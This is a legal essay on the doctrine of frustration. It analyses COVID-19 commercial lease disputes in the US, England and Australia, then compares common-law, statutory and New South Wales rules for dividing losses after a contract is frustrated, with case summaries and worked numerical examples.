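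Roti, a chain of Mediterranean restaurants, leased space in a Chicago office building for 12 years from January 2017. The lease allowed it to sell food "for on and off premises consumption". Roti closed the restaurant on 18 March 2020 and stopped paying the rent, which was more than $13,000 a month. The restaurant was still closed in December, when Roti's chief executive said it could not operate there while keeping people apart.

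Roti relied on *Levy v. Johnston & Hunt* (1922), in which an Illinois court released a saloon keeper from his lease because it allowed only the sale of alcohol. The landlord replied that no order had made it illegal to run a restaurant. The trial judge ruled for Roti on 8 January 2021. According to Buchalter's *Impossible, Impractical, Frustrating, or Simply Unfortunate* (2022), the judge reasoned that restaurants could not pay their staff under the restrictions, and he suspended the rent until Roti could return to full capacity.

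The Appellate Court of Illinois reversed this decision in *55 Jackson Acquisition, LLC v. Roti Restaurants, LLC* (2022), but did not rule for the landlord either. The judges agreed that neither side could have foreseen the pandemic. According to Buchalter, they sent the case back because the landlord had evidence that a Starbucks and a Potbelly sandwich shop in the same building had stayed open for much of the time. Roti said that those businesses had different layouts and ways of working. The trial court therefore had to determine whether Roti had tried every practical way to keep operating. That question is sensible, but it belongs more to impossibility than to frustration, and Roti's argument was difficult under either doctrine because the lease expressly allowed takeaway.

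A closer case arose in Maryland, where David and Carolyn Marquis ran a brewery and restaurant in Annapolis under a five-year lease due to end on 31 December 2020. The state stopped indoor service on 16 March. The couple asked the landlord for relief from the April rent, but they could not agree on terms. They gave notice on 23 April and returned the keys on 3 May. Outdoor service resumed on 29 May, and indoor service at half capacity on 12 June. The landlord sued for $79,533.45 in rent.

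In *Critzos, II v. Marquis* (2023), the Appellate Court of Maryland reversed a trial judge's decision to excuse a couple from paying for the rest of a lease. The trial judge had ruled that a COVID-19 order made the lease's only purpose illegal. People knew in 2015 that epidemics happened, but the appellate judges agreed that nobody could reasonably have foreseen disruption on this scale. The couple still lost because the lease permitted a "Brewery/Pub" without excluding takeaway, which the judges said the state had allowed throughout.

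The Appellate Court of Maryland compared the brewery with a fine-dining restaurant in a Connecticut case, *AGW Sono Partners v. Downtown Soho* (2022). The restaurant had tried takeaway and found it unprofitable, but Connecticut's highest court still held the tenant to its lease. Caffé Nero's lease, by contrast, had required a particular kind of sit-down café.

The Maryland tenants had a stronger case than most for two reasons. Indoor service had stopped for almost a third of the nine and a half months left on their lease, and they had given the premises back, so they were not asking to occupy them rent-free. The judges mentioned that the lease ran until the end of the year, but they did not compare the length of the stoppage with the time left on the lease.

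The judges also treated frustration and legal impossibility as linked closely enough to analyze together, and asked whether the orders had made it legally impossible to perform the lease. This set the standard too high, because a tenant can nearly always pay rent legally. They should have asked how much of a brewery's value remains when it can sell only takeaway. The couple might still have lost, since they left six weeks before indoor service resumed.

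### The wax centre in Shrewsbury

The availability of takeaway does not explain the Massachusetts Appeals Court's decision in *Inland Commercial Real Estate Services, LLC v. ASA EWC, LLC* (2023), because the tenant could not provide its service by takeaway or delivery. The tenant ran a European Wax Center, a hair-removal salon, in a shopping centre under a ten-year lease signed in September 2016. The state closed the salon for the same three months that it closed Caffé Nero's indoor seating. The tenant stayed in the premises and had resumed trading by July.

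By September 2020 the landlord was claiming $55,531.66. The tenant then made only two more payments, and a trial judge awarded the landlord possession and $86,841.64. On appeal the tenant challenged only the rent for the three months of closure, roughly $20,000 at a monthly rent of between $6,260 and $7,011.20. It argued that the error over this rent also made the landlord's notice invalid.

The judges upheld the award. They listed what other courts had considered in pandemic cases:

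- the length of the closure compared with the lease, and how far into the lease it came;
- whether the tenant stayed in possession, and whether it could have reopened afterwards;
- whether the lease allowed a use that the orders did not ban.

A three-month closure more than three years into a ten-year lease did not destroy the lease's purpose, and the tenant could still sell some goods. The judges noted that Salinger's decision did not bind them, but they did not discuss its reasoning. They held that temporary frustration, even if it applied, would only have suspended the rent.

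Tenants could lose whether they reopened or moved out. The wax centre's reopening counted against it because it showed that the lease still had a purpose. But in a Pennsylvania case that the Massachusetts Appeals Court cited, tenants who had moved out lost partly because they could have reopened in June 2020 if they had stayed. Both results follow from the view that a few months' closure cannot frustrate a long lease, whatever the tenant does during the closure.

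Fitness International tried to avoid this problem in California by dividing the lease into months. According to Justia's *Fitness International v. KB Salt Lake III*, it argued that the lease was a "monthly installment contract", so the purpose of each month of closure could be frustrated separately. The court rejected the claim. Fitness had stopped construction although the orders allowed it to continue, and the judges did not accept that California law recognises temporary frustration. The argument was ingenious, but a ten-year lease normally binds the tenant through a bad month, just as it prevents the landlord from evicting him to let the premises at a higher rent.

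| Case | Lease | Closure in 2020 | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Caffé Nero* (Massachusetts, 2021) | 15 years from June 2017 | No indoor service for three months | Rent excused for those months | The lease allowed only a sit-down café |
| *Gap v. 170 Broadway* (New York, 2021) | 10 years | About three months | Tenant lost | It had not lost the whole benefit of the lease |
| *Valentino* (New York, 2022) | Length not stated in the ruling | About ten weeks before kerbside sales | Tenant lost | The purpose had not completely failed |
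| *Roti* (Illinois, 2022) | 12 years from January 2017 | Tenant closed on 18 March and was still closed in December | Tenant's win reversed; case sent back | Dispute over whether it could have traded |
| *Critzos* (Maryland, 2023) | 5 years, to December 2020 | No indoor service for almost three months | Tenants' win reversed | The lease and the orders allowed takeaway |
| *Inland* (Massachusetts, 2023) | 10 years from September 2016 | Three months | Tenant lost | Short closure in a long lease; rent at most suspended |
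| *Fitness v. City Center* (Minnesota, 2024) | In force since 2007 | About three and a half months in two periods | Tenant lost | Rent at most suspended |

### A Chicago restaurant with a better clause

Some tenants did not need to argue frustration because their leases gave them relief. *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020) concerned a Chicago restaurant that had gone into bankruptcy shortly before the state stopped indoor dining. Its lease had a force majeure clause that excused either party when government orders hindered its performance. The clause excluded a mere lack of money but, unlike the one in Caffé Nero's lease, did not require rent to be paid regardless.

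The bankruptcy judge held that the clause excused part of the rent. The tenant could still have used its kitchen for takeaway, and the judge accepted an estimate that the kitchen took up about a quarter of the space. The tenant therefore owed at least 25 per cent of the rent from April onwards. It owed the March rent in full because that had fallen due before the order.

Floor area is a rough measure, since a kitchen may account for more or less than a quarter of a restaurant's income. The judge could set a figure between full rent and none, which frustration does not normally allow, because he was applying a term of the lease.

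The outcomes differ for a restaurant that pays $10,000 a month in rent and loses indoor dining for three months. If its lease has the Chicago clause and the same proportion of its space is usable, it owes $7,500 for those three months. Under Salinger's approach, it owes nothing. If section 269 applies, it owes $30,000 when the ban ends. If the court rejects frustration, it owes the $30,000 on the usual dates.

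### How often tenants won

The Massachusetts Appeals Court wrote in 2023 that the "vast majority" of courts had refused to apply frustration to temporary pandemic closures. Schwartz had written a year earlier that courts were rejecting it almost every time, and named Caffé Nero's case as the exception. Both statements are informed impressions rather than counts. The *Collection of New York Cases Rejecting Impossibility and Frustration of Purpose Theories* cannot provide a success rate either, because it lists only failed claims and is not presented as complete.

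Tenants did somewhat better at first than these summaries suggest. Trial judges in Chicago and Annapolis also excused rent, and their rulings stood until the appeals. Published decisions leave out tenants who settled, some of whom got relief that a court would have refused. Tenants with strong cases were more likely to get good offers, so the claims that reached judgment may have been weaker than average.

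### Whether the courts were too strict

Schwartz argues that the frustration doctrine was designed for events like a once-in-a-lifetime pandemic. Neither landlords nor tenants caused it, and the judges in Illinois and Maryland agreed that the parties could not have foreseen it. If frustration does not help a business when the government has outlawed the only use its lease permits, it is hard to see when it would.

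The more specific complaint is that section 269 postpones the tenant's rent without replacing the use he lost. When a builder suspends work and resumes it later, the customer still gets the building. But a tenant pays each month's rent for the use of the premises in that month, so paying April's rent in July does not get him back the use he lost in April. Measuring three months against ten years also hides the fact that a tenant like the wax centre may have lost nearly everything it was paying for during those months.

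The main reply is that frustration ends a contract, and these tenants wanted to keep their leases. If a tenant could skip rent for a month when its business was closed and still keep the lease, the landlord would bear the whole loss and remain bound for years, possibly at a rent that had become too low.

Courts also had reasons for keeping the doctrine narrow. In *Le Fort Enterprises, Inc. vs. Lantern 18, LLC* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused to excuse a company from the remaining payments on a cleaning franchise it had bought in 2015, even though the pandemic had stopped its work. The contract gave the buyer a $15,000 credit if sales were poor after the first six months, but no protection after that. The court stressed that contracts must remain certain. The law firm Hinckley Allen pointed out that the court did not rule out frustration in other pandemic cases.

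The appeal courts were probably right about most of these leases. Gap and Valentino could not reasonably end their leases over a closure of a few months, and the leases of restaurants that could sell takeaway still served part of their purpose. The criticism is strongest for businesses such as the wax centre, whose work the state banned outright. The dates of the ban were public, so a court could easily have calculated the rent for those months. But cancelling that rent would have changed the lease rather than ended it, and a tenant who wants that protection needs a clause like the one in the Chicago restaurant's lease.

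## COVID-19 lease cases in the United Kingdom and Australia

Like most American tenants, English tenants wanted to keep their premises without paying for the months of closure. In the leading decision, *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd & Ors v Cine-UK Ltd*, Dagnall (2021) ruled on 22 April 2021 for the landlords of a cinema in Bristol, a bingo hall in Dagenham and a Sports Direct shop in Blackpool. He was a Master, a High Court judicial officer who ranks below its judges and mainly handles the pre-trial stages of claims.

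### Three tenants and no trial

The landlords had asked for summary judgment, which a court grants when the defendant has no real prospect of success and there is no other compelling reason for a trial. A realistic defence is enough to defeat the request, even if it is unlikely to win. After four days of argument, Dagnall accepted that the tenants had a good case that they could not in practice trade as their leases required, but he decided that none of their reasons for withholding rent was strong enough to go to trial. The tenants said the pandemic was unprecedented and deserved a full investigation. He replied that the facts were public knowledge and that nobody had suggested evidence that would add to them.

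Deltic, a nightclub company, argued in a related case that frustration had ended its leases altogether, but it settled in December 2020. The remaining tenants asked only for a "temporary frustration", which would cancel the rent during the closures and leave the leases in force afterwards.

### Why the rent was not suspended

Dagnall rejected this for two reasons. First, English law has no temporary frustration, because frustration ends a contract permanently. Second, frustration applies only when an event makes performance radically different, so a closure too minor to end a lease cannot suspend it either. He added that if temporary frustration existed, the warehouse in *National Carriers* would have been a classic case of it, yet the tenant there had to pay rent.

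The warehouse point is the most persuasive, since a Master could hardly give these tenants a remedy that the House of Lords had not given a tenant whose premises were unusable for 20 months. The argument about radical difference is partly circular, because someone who proposes a milder remedy will naturally propose a lower threshold for it.

In *National Carriers*, Lord Simon suggested making the doctrine more flexible for leases, because justice might require the parties to share a loss that frustration puts entirely on one of them. Dagnall took him to mean that this would need an Act of Parliament. In the passage Dagnall quotes, Lord Simon criticises the 1943 Act but does not say whether Parliament or the judges should make the change.

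The tenants also argued that a person need not perform a duty while the law forbids it. The landlords agreed, but pointed out that paying rent had been legal throughout. They were supported by *John Lewis v Viscount Chelsea* (1994), in which a tenant had promised to rebuild its premises but could not get official consent. The judge excused the tenant from rebuilding for the time being, but said that such an excuse would be no defence to a claim for rent.

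### Closure against the time remaining

No tenant still claimed that its lease had ended, but Dagnall explained why such a claim would have failed. A court has to look forward from each relevant date and ask how long reasonable business people would have expected the disruption to last. He put the longest reasonable expectation at 18 months, or less for shops, and compared that period with the time that would remain on each lease.

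| Tenant | Left after an 18-month closure | Closure as a share of the time left when it began |
|---|---|---|
| Cine-UK | 12.5 years | 11 per cent |
| Mecca Bingo | 11 years | 12 per cent |
| Sports Direct | More than 1 year | Less than 60 per cent |

Dagnall gave the original term of Cine-UK's lease as 20 years, which must be a slip. A 20-year lease dated January 2002 would have had less than two years left in March 2020, but his comparison depends on there being 14 years left. The Court of Appeal later gave the term as 35 years.

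The cinema and the bingo hall were clearly weaker cases than the warehouse, where the closure took up about 36 per cent of the remaining term. Dagnall acknowledged that the closure took up a larger share of the shop's term than of the warehouse's, but he still thought that a year was a significant period. The shop had also been able to open for part of 2020, and by April 2021 it was open again with about 18 months left. That is a sound reason for treating it differently from the warehouse, which was useless throughout its closure.

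Tenants of business premises in England generally have a statutory right to renew their leases or receive compensation, and these tenants would have lost that right if their leases had ended. He thought this factor, which the House of Lords had not discussed, also raised the level of disruption needed to justify ending the leases. He left open the position of a tenant whose lease was due to expire during a lockdown.

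### What Picturehouse argued instead

Picturehouse ran a cinema at the Trocadero in central London. Simmons & Simmons' *Covid-19 & rent arrears* (2021) reports that the cinema opened on only 71 days between 23 March 2020 and 16 May 2021 and took £247,000, down 97 per cent from £8.92 million in the equivalent period two years earlier. The landlord claimed about £2.9 million.

Travers Smith's *London Trocadero v Picturehouse Cinemas* explains that frustration had already failed for other tenants, and Picturehouse relied on two other arguments. It argued that its leases contained unwritten terms suspending the rent, and that there had been a failure of consideration, which English lawyers now often call a failure of basis. The High Court rejected both arguments in 2021. The judge thought that failure of basis should not be a defence to rent due under a continuing lease, because that would in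 effect allow "temporary or partial frustration" under another name.

The Court of Appeal heard Picturehouse's and Cine-UK's appeals together in June 2022. Neither tenant argued frustration, according to Falcon Chambers' *Is there any room for the doctrine of failure of basis* (2022), an article by two barristers who had represented the landlords before Dagnall. Both tenants lost on every ground.

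#### The rent-suspension clause

Cine-UK's lease suspended the rent if an insured risk "destroyed or damaged" the property and made it unfit for occupation. According to Taylor Wessing's *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Limited v Cine-UK Limited* (2022), the company argued that "damaged" had to cover financial loss as well, because the insured risks included strikes, which need not harm a building. The judges replied that a strike can lead to physical damage, and that the clause went on to deal with rebuilding. Carroll's *Bank of New York Mellon (International) v Cine-UK Limited* (2022) records that they also held that a financial loss could be suffered only by the tenant's business, not by the building.

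Cine-UK's argument about insurance was more sympathetic, because its landlord had bought a policy that covered disease and loss of rent and had charged Cine-UK the premium. But the policy protected the landlord's income, which was not lost as long as Cine-UK still owed the rent. According to Shoosmiths, the Court of Appeal held that Cine-UK's decision not to pay, rather than the pandemic, had caused the loss.

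The result seems unfair to a company that had paid for the cover. Dagnall had said that a term requiring the landlords to insure the rent in these circumstances would have been "fair and reasonable and equitable", but English judges add a term to a contract only if it is obvious or necessary. Cine-UK could have bought its own business interruption insurance.

#### The implied terms

Picturehouse proposed two terms. One would suspend the rent whenever it was illegal to use the premises as a cinema. The other would make rent payable only when the cinema could open with roughly the attendance both sides had expected when they signed.

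The leases worked without either term because they set out what each side must do if the cinema had to close. They listed when the rent would stop, and the tenant had to pay in all other circumstances. The Trocadero lease also stated that the landlord did not guarantee that anyone could lawfully run a cinema there. The proposed term about attendance was also hard to support because the original lease dated from 1994. Dorsey (2022) notes that the court had no evidence of the attendance the parties had expected, and that any expert evidence might well have been disputed.

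#### Failure of consideration

If someone pays money on a shared understanding that the recipient may keep it only if some condition is met, they can usually recover it if the condition fails. The failure has to be total, and a few months without films could not be a total failure of a 35-year lease. The tenants therefore divided their leases into periods and argued that the consideration for each period of illegality had failed completely. A gym chain had tried a similar argument in California, treating its lease as a series of monthly contracts.

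The Court of Appeal held that the tenants were paying for the grant of the premises for 35 years, with exclusive possession, which they still had. It also held that a claim for the return of money could not contradict a contract still in force, and that the leases had no gap for such a claim to fill. The restriction to cinema use did not help the tenants. Carroll notes that Cine-UK could change the use with its landlord's consent, and that Picturehouse had promised to comply with any statutory obligations affecting the premises. The judges did not decide whether rent can be divided up by time.

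This account of what the rent pays for is hard to reconcile with *National Carriers*, where Lord Simon said that the tenant had bargained for the use of a warehouse and not for a term of years. Falcon Chambers concedes that the cinemas' argument partly resembled his. The length of the lease better explains the result, because even a tenant who bargains for 35 years of use receives nearly all of it if the premises are closed for one or two years.

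### The arithmetic of a 35-year lease

Taylor Wessing gives the period of closure and restricted opening as 22 March 2020 to 18 July 2021, which is almost 16 months, or 3.8 per cent of a 35-year lease. Thompson-Copsey's *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd v Cine-UK Ltd* dates Cine-UK's lease to 1999, which fits the 14 years that Dagnall thought were left in March 2020. The interruption took up 9.5 per cent of those 14 years.

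Both figures overstate what the law prevented, because the cinemas could open for part of the time and sometimes stayed closed for commercial reasons. Sixteen months would match the warehouse's 36 per cent only if the cinema lease had about 44 months left to run. The warehouse tenant lost even at that percentage.

The same interruption looks much more serious if a court counts only the rent for those months. Picturehouse owed its full rent for a period in which it earned less than 3 per cent of its usual income. The choice of period therefore decides most of these cases, and the English courts compare the interruption with the whole lease or with what remains of it.

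### A roast duck restaurant in Sydney

The tenant in *Cao v ISPT* (2024) had a much shorter lease. Its restaurant in central Sydney closed on 23 March 2020, six months into a three-year term, and never reopened. The company went into liquidation, and the landlords sued its two guarantors for A$4.23 million. Hearsay's *No Contractual Frustration of Restaurant Lease Arising from Pandemic Restrictions* reprints much of Justice Kirk's judgment for the New South Wales Court of Appeal.

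Kirk drew four factors from *National Carriers*:

- how severely the event restricts the use that the lease specifies;
- how long the disruption lasts compared with the lease;
- whether the tenant still holds something of value;
- which side the lease makes responsible for the risk.

The last factor was enough to defeat the guarantors. Under one clause, the tenant's ability to use the premises as a restaurant was "at the tenant's own risk". Kirk held that this covered government restrictions, so frustration could not apply.

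He considered the other factors anyway. The restaurant could sell only takeaway food for ten weeks, or 6.4 per cent of the term. It could then seat 100 people for a month and 200, or 80 per cent of its capacity, from 1 July. The guarantors claimed that the rules would have forced them to replace the tables and remove partitions, but they had misread the rules.

On value, the court noted that the tenant could have transferred the lease but never tried, and that in July 2020 the guarantors had offered to reopen under a new lease at half the rent. The offer is weaker evidence than the judges suggested, because it shows that the premises were worth something, not that anyone would have taken over the lease at full rent. Kirk was right, though, that a court should count government help. The tenant had probably qualified for wage subsidies and for a scheme that required landlords to renegotiate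 rent in good faith, but there was no evidence that it had asked for a reduction under that scheme.

The guarantors argued that the orders turned an expensive restaurant into a radically different business. Kirk answered that the test concerns the rights and duties under the contract, although the effect on a business can help show the contract's purpose. He quoted an example from *Scanlan's New Neon v Tooheys* (1943), in which a man who buys boots must still pay for them even if an accident then leaves him unable to wear them.

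In that case, Australian advertisers had hired signs for five-year terms before a wartime blackout, and the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, made them keep paying. The owner had spent heavily on putting up the signs and had not guaranteed that the advertisers could light them, and people could still see the signs by day. By contrast, the California court in the dispute over unlit neon signs had dismissed daytime use as too minor to matter.

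Australian judges accept that an event can destroy a contract's purpose. In *Brisbane City Council v Group Projects* (1979), a developer had promised to build roads and other works if the council got its land rezoned for housing. The state then took the land. The developer could still have built most of the works, but Justice Stephen held that frustration had released it from its promise because it no longer had a reason to build them.

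In *Cao & Anor v ISPT Pty Ltd* (Gageler, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), the High Court of Australia refused the guarantors permission to appeal on 5 December 2024 because it saw no legal question of public importance and too little prospect of success. The refusal leaves formally undecided whether frustration can end a lease in Australia, since both sides had adopted the English view that it can, very rarely.

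### Whether courts should be able to suspend rent

American courts have been more willing to consider suspending rent, because section 269 of the Restatement provides for it. The tenant usually has to pay the full rent in both countries, but under section 269 he pays when the closure ends, whereas in England he must pay on the usual dates or be in default. Cancelling the rent, as the Massachusetts judge did for Caffè Nero, goes further than section 269 normally allows.

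The main argument for the English rule is certainty. The Trocadero cinema was sometimes closed by law, sometimes closed by choice, and sometimes open. A judge who suspended its rent would have to decide which days counted, and landlords would not know when to expect payment. The parties had also agreed on when rent would stop, and a landlord may need the rent to repay loans.

The case for suspension is that a tenant needs relief most while it has no income. Full frustration does not help a business that wants to reopen, and it would put the whole loss on the landlord. Suspension only postpones the rent and leaves the cost of the closure with the tenant, so Dagnall's concern about overturning the agreed allocation of risk is a much weaker objection to it.

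A power to postpone rent for a closure imposed by law would therefore be reasonable, but English judges could not easily have created one in these cases. Tenants also had some other protection. Dorsey mentions the pandemic moratoriums that limited how landlords could recover arrears, and Forsters says arbitration under the Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022 was the only way left for tenants to avoid paying in full.

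## Who bears the loss: full discharge, restitution and sharing

Frustration releases both sides from what they still have to do under the contract. By then one of them may have paid a deposit, and the other may have spent money preparing to perform. A court that finds the contract frustrated must still decide whether the deposit should be returned and who pays for the wasted preparations.

### Two rooms in Pall Mall

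In *Chandler v Webster* (1904), Mr Webster had agreed to let Mr Chandler a room in Pall Mall for the first coronation procession. Both men understood that Chandler would pay the price of £141 15s before the day. He had paid £100 when the King fell ill. Chandler sued to get it back, and Webster claimed the remaining £41 15s. The Court of Appeal found for Webster on both claims.

Chandler argued that he had received nothing for his money, so there had been a total failure of consideration. Collins, the senior judge, replied that this argument would work only if frustration wiped out the contract from the beginning. In his view, frustration ended the contract from the event onward, so whatever the parties had already done under it stood, as did any debt that had already fallen due. Collins admitted that the rule was "to some extent an arbitrary one", but defended it by saying that time had passed,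 both sides might have changed their positions, and a court could not work out their rights exactly.

This rule made the hirer's loss depend on when payment was due, although lawyers often say that it leaves losses where they fall. The court made Chandler pay another £41 15s for a room that no longer had a procession to overlook, so he lost the whole price. Henry, who had hired rooms in the same street, lost only his £25 deposit, a third of his price, because his balance was not yet overdue. If Chandler and Webster had fixed payment for the morning of 26 June, and Chandler had waited until then, he would have owed nothing.

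In his American treatise *The Law of Quasi Contracts*, Woodward called this "a strange doctrine". A contract to pay £141 for the use of a room had become a contract to pay £100 for nothing. He accepted that a refund might sometimes be unfair to an owner who had changed his position, but thought the owner should have to prove it. He believed the best argument for the decision was that a customer who pays in advance accepts the risk of postponement. Even this argument is doubtful, because an owner may want early payment just to make sure the customer pays at all.

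### What the Fibrosa decision changed

The rule lasted until 1942, when the House of Lords overruled it in *Fibrosa v. Fairbairn* (usually cited as a 1943 case). In July 1939 a Polish company had paid a Leeds manufacturer £1,000 towards specially made textile machinery, which it was to ship to Gdynia, in Poland. The manufacturer had made part of the machinery when war broke out and German forces occupied the port.

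The Polish company got its £1,000 back because it had paid for machines and received only a promise of them. Viscount Simon explained that "consideration" has two meanings. When a court asks whether people have made a contract, one side's promise can be the consideration for the other's. But when it asks whether someone has received what he paid for, the consideration is the performance of that promise.

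This removed Collins's main objection without treating the contract as void from the start. It also meant that when the customer had received nothing, the outcome no longer depended on the payment date, since he could recover what he had paid and refuse to pay what he still owed.

The decision left three gaps, which the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Frustrated Contracts* (1976), an official Australian report, illustrates with simple cases:

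- **Wasted spending.** The Leeds company had to return the whole payment, although it had spent money on the order and might not find another buyer for half-built special machinery.
- **Partial failure.** A theatre producer pays half an actor's fee in advance for a three-month run, and frustration ends the contract after one performance. The producer recovers nothing, because one performance means that the failure was not total.
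- **Unpaid work.** A builder is to be paid when he finishes the brickwork of a house, and frustration ends the contract just before that. The landowner keeps nearly finished walls and owes nothing for them.

*Fibrosa* had therefore reduced the unfairness but also shifted it from the customer, who could lose his money for nothing under the old rule, to the supplier, who could now lose his costs.

### The 1943 Act: money paid in advance

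Parliament responded with the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943. Under section 1(2), a party can recover money it paid before the contract ended and no longer owes money that was due but unpaid. The failure of consideration need not be total, so the theatre producer can now ask for his money back.

A proviso then protects the party who received the payment or was due to receive it. If he had already spent money on performing the contract, the court may let him keep or recover some of the advance to cover his expenses, if it considers this just. The amount can't exceed either his expenses or what the other side had paid or owed before the event. His expenses may include a reasonable sum for overheads and his own work.

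Because of the second limit, the payment date still matters. A supplier who spent £5,000 and took a £1,000 deposit can recover at most £1,000 of his costs. If he took no deposit and no payment was due, he recovers nothing under this subsection. An official committee suggested in 1939 that a supplier who asks for money in advance probably means to protect himself against loss. The NSW Law Reform Commission doubted this, since he may just need the cash to start work, and it saw no reason why a deposit should determine who pays the wasted costs.

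Mr Justice Garland had to apply the proviso in *Gamerco v ICM* (1995). The rock group Guns N' Roses was due to play at Atlético Madrid's stadium in July 1992. A few days before the concert, the authorities banned use of the stadium because they doubted that its concrete was safe. Gamerco, the Spanish promoter, had paid $412,500 in advance and owed a further $362,500. It had spent about $450,000 on the concert, while the group's side had spent about $50,000.

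Garland could have let the group keep $50,000 to cover its expenses, or half of that, but he ordered it to return the whole $412,500. He did not think the Act required him to let the group keep all its expenses or to divide them equally, and he read the proviso as giving him broad discretion to do justice in the circumstances. Because Gamerco had lost much more, he left the group to bear its own loss.

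The order was fair within the Act's narrow limits. The two sides had wasted about $500,000 between them. Gamerco would bear at least $450,000 of that whatever Garland decided, because under the proviso a court can reduce a refund but cannot order the recipient to contribute to the payer's costs. To divide the loss equally, the group would have had to pay Gamerco $200,000 on top of the refund.

### The 1943 Act: benefits other than money

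Section 1(3) covers work and goods. If one party has gained a "valuable benefit" from the other's performance before the frustrating event, the court may award the other party a just sum, up to the value of the benefit. The court must consider the benefited party's expenses and how the event affected the benefit.

The Act had been in force for more than thirty years when the New South Wales commissioners wrote, and they knew of no reported decision on it. The leading case on section 1(3), *BP v Hunt*, followed soon after. Nelson Bunker Hunt, a Texan oilman, held an oil concession in the Libyan desert. In 1960 BP agreed to explore and develop it in return for a half share. BP was also to recover much of its spending from Hunt's share of the oil. The field turned out to be enormous and began producing in 1967. Libya took BP's interest in December 1971, before BP had recovered everything it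 expected.

Mr Justice Robert Goff first valued the benefit and then assessed the just sum. He held that a benefit normally means the end product of the work rather than the work itself. BP's end product was the increase in the value of Hunt's concession, but Libya's seizure of the field had destroyed most of that increase. Hunt was left with the oil he had already received and his claim to compensation from Libya. Goff valued BP's contribution to these at about $85 million, which was the upper limit for the award. To assess the just sum, he took the value of what BP had provided, less what it had already received, and awarded about $35 million. The House of Lords upheld the award.

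BP did well because oil had flowed for more than four years before the frustrating event. Goff's definition is much harsher on someone whose work is destroyed. In *Appleby v. Myers* (1867), engineers were installing machinery in a factory when a fire destroyed the factory and their work, and the common law gave them nothing. If the benefit is the end product and the court must allow for the effect of the fire, they would probably still get nothing under section 1(3). This is defensible as a rule about gains, since the owner has no machinery, but it leaves the engineers unpaid even though they did their work properly and were no more responsible for the fire than he was.

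*Repeal the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943* (2023), a book chapter, argues for returning to the common law as *Fibrosa* left it. It says the Act confuses two kinds of claim: one that, after a contract has been set aside, unwinds everything both parties did, and one that returns a performance a party gave on a condition that has failed. The distinction explains well why Chandler should have had his £100 back. It does not help the Leeds company with its costs, and whether that is a defect depends on whether the law should share losses or only return gains.

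### Restitution and an unused power in America

American law allowed restitution earlier and more directly. Section 468 of the first Restatement (1932) let a party recover the value of what he had done before performance became impossible. It measured that value by how far his work had advanced the object of the contract, and capped recovery at a proportionate part of the price. The 1981 Restatement also gives each side restitution for the benefits it has conferred, so a customer in Chandler's position would normally recover his payment.

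Section 272(2) goes further by allowing the court to grant whatever relief it considers just if the other rules would still leave an injustice. The relief can protect the parties' "reliance interests", which include money a party spent because it was counting on the contract. On its face, this would let a judge make the kind of contribution order that Garland could not make.

Wirtz writes that lawyers seldom use the power and may not know to look for it, since it comes at the end of the chapter. His example is *Asphalt International v. Enterprise Shipping*, in which another vessel rammed a chartered tanker. The tanker was worth about $750,000, and repairs would have cost about $1.5 million. Its owner ended the charter, sold the tanker for scrap and collected $1,335,000 in insurance. Asphalt, the charterer, claimed $1,278,831 for lost business and profits. The court held that repair was impracticable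 and released the owner, so Asphalt recovered nothing.

Wirtz agrees that making the owner repair the ship would have been senseless, but thinks the court could have ordered it to share the insurance money. Asphalt's lawyers seem never to have asked for this. Because Asphalt was claiming lost profit, which the words about reliance do not clearly cover, it would have had to depend on the more general reference to justice. An English court would have had less freedom, because section 1(5) of the 1943 Act requires it to ignore insurance money when it adjusts the parties' accounts, unless the contract or legislation required the insurance. The rule is useful for protecting people who sensibly insure themselves, but it would have shielded this owner too.

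Asphalt's experience was typical. In T. Ward Chapman's 1960 survey, 26 of the 29 decisions granting relief simply declared the contract at an end. Critics have also opposed greater use of the power. Wirtz cites the legal scholar John Dawson's argument that a court that starts revising frustrated contracts will find it hard to stop.

### Equal division in New South Wales

The commissioners in New South Wales wanted a rule that would share losses without leaving the amount to a judge. They recommended the following steps:

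1. Each side returns the money it has received, and debts that were due before the event lapse.
2. A party who has received part of the performance pays a proportionate part of the contract price for it, less any value it has lost because the rest will not follow.
3. If the cost of performance, after allowing for anything useful that is left over, exceeds that payment, the parties share the excess equally.
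4. They also share equally the cost of work that never reached the other side.

The second step applies the original bargain to whatever changed hands. In the report's example, a buyer has agreed to pay $200 for a pair of earrings worth only $100 and has received one of them. He starts with half the price, $100. The earring would have been worth $50 in the pair but is worth $20 alone, so he deducts $30 and pays $70. He pays $50 more than the earring is worth, but only because he agreed to pay too much for the pair.

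Another of the report's examples shows how the sharing step works. An engineer spends $7,000 on machinery, delivers pieces for which the customer must pay $1,500, and keeps undelivered pieces worth $2,000. He is still $3,500 short. The customer pays him half of that, so each loses $1,750. The result is the same if the customer had paid a deposit, because the engineer returns it first.

Equal sharing could tempt a supplier to spend carelessly, since his customer would pay half. The scheme therefore counts only what a party reasonably spent, and it limits the cost of delivered work to the proportionate price. A court may also replace the whole calculation if it would cause manifest injustice. The commissioners thought a judge would rarely need to do so. As an example of when a judge might, they described a father who sells sheep to his son on three years' credit. If the contract ended on the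 first day, the scheme would make the son pay at once for the sheep he had received.

New South Wales adopted the main features of the scheme in its Frustrated Contracts Act 1978.

### A £75 room under four rules

Suppose a customer hires a room for £75 to watch a procession and pays £25 in advance. The owner spends £30 on benches and decorations that will be worthless afterwards. The procession is cancelled before the remaining £50 falls due, and the contract ends. Their combined loss is £30, and the rules differ only in how they divide it between the customer and the owner.

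Under *Chandler* the owner keeps the £25, so he loses £5 and the customer loses £25. Under *Fibrosa* he returns it and loses the full £30. The 1943 Act lets a judge choose any result between those two. Under equal division the customer contributes £15 to the benches, so the owner refunds £10 of the £25.

The payment terms matter at least as much as the choice of rule, as the other columns show.

| Rule | Nothing due before the event | £25 paid | Whole £75 paid |
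|---|---|---|---|
| *Chandler* | Customer loses £0, owner £30 | Customer loses £25, owner £5 | Customer loses £75, owner gains £45 |
| *Fibrosa* | Customer loses £0, owner £30 | Customer loses £0, owner £30 | Customer loses £0, owner £30 |
| 1943 Act | Customer loses £0, owner £30 | Customer loses £0 to £25, owner the rest of the £30 | Customer loses £0 to £30, owner the rest of the £30 |
| Equal division | Each loses £15 | Each loses £15 | Each loses £15 |

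The owner can profit from the cancellation only under *Chandler*. Equal division is the only rule that requires a contribution from a customer who has paid nothing and owes nothing yet. If the benches could be sold for £10 afterwards, the shared loss would fall to £20 and each side would bear £10.

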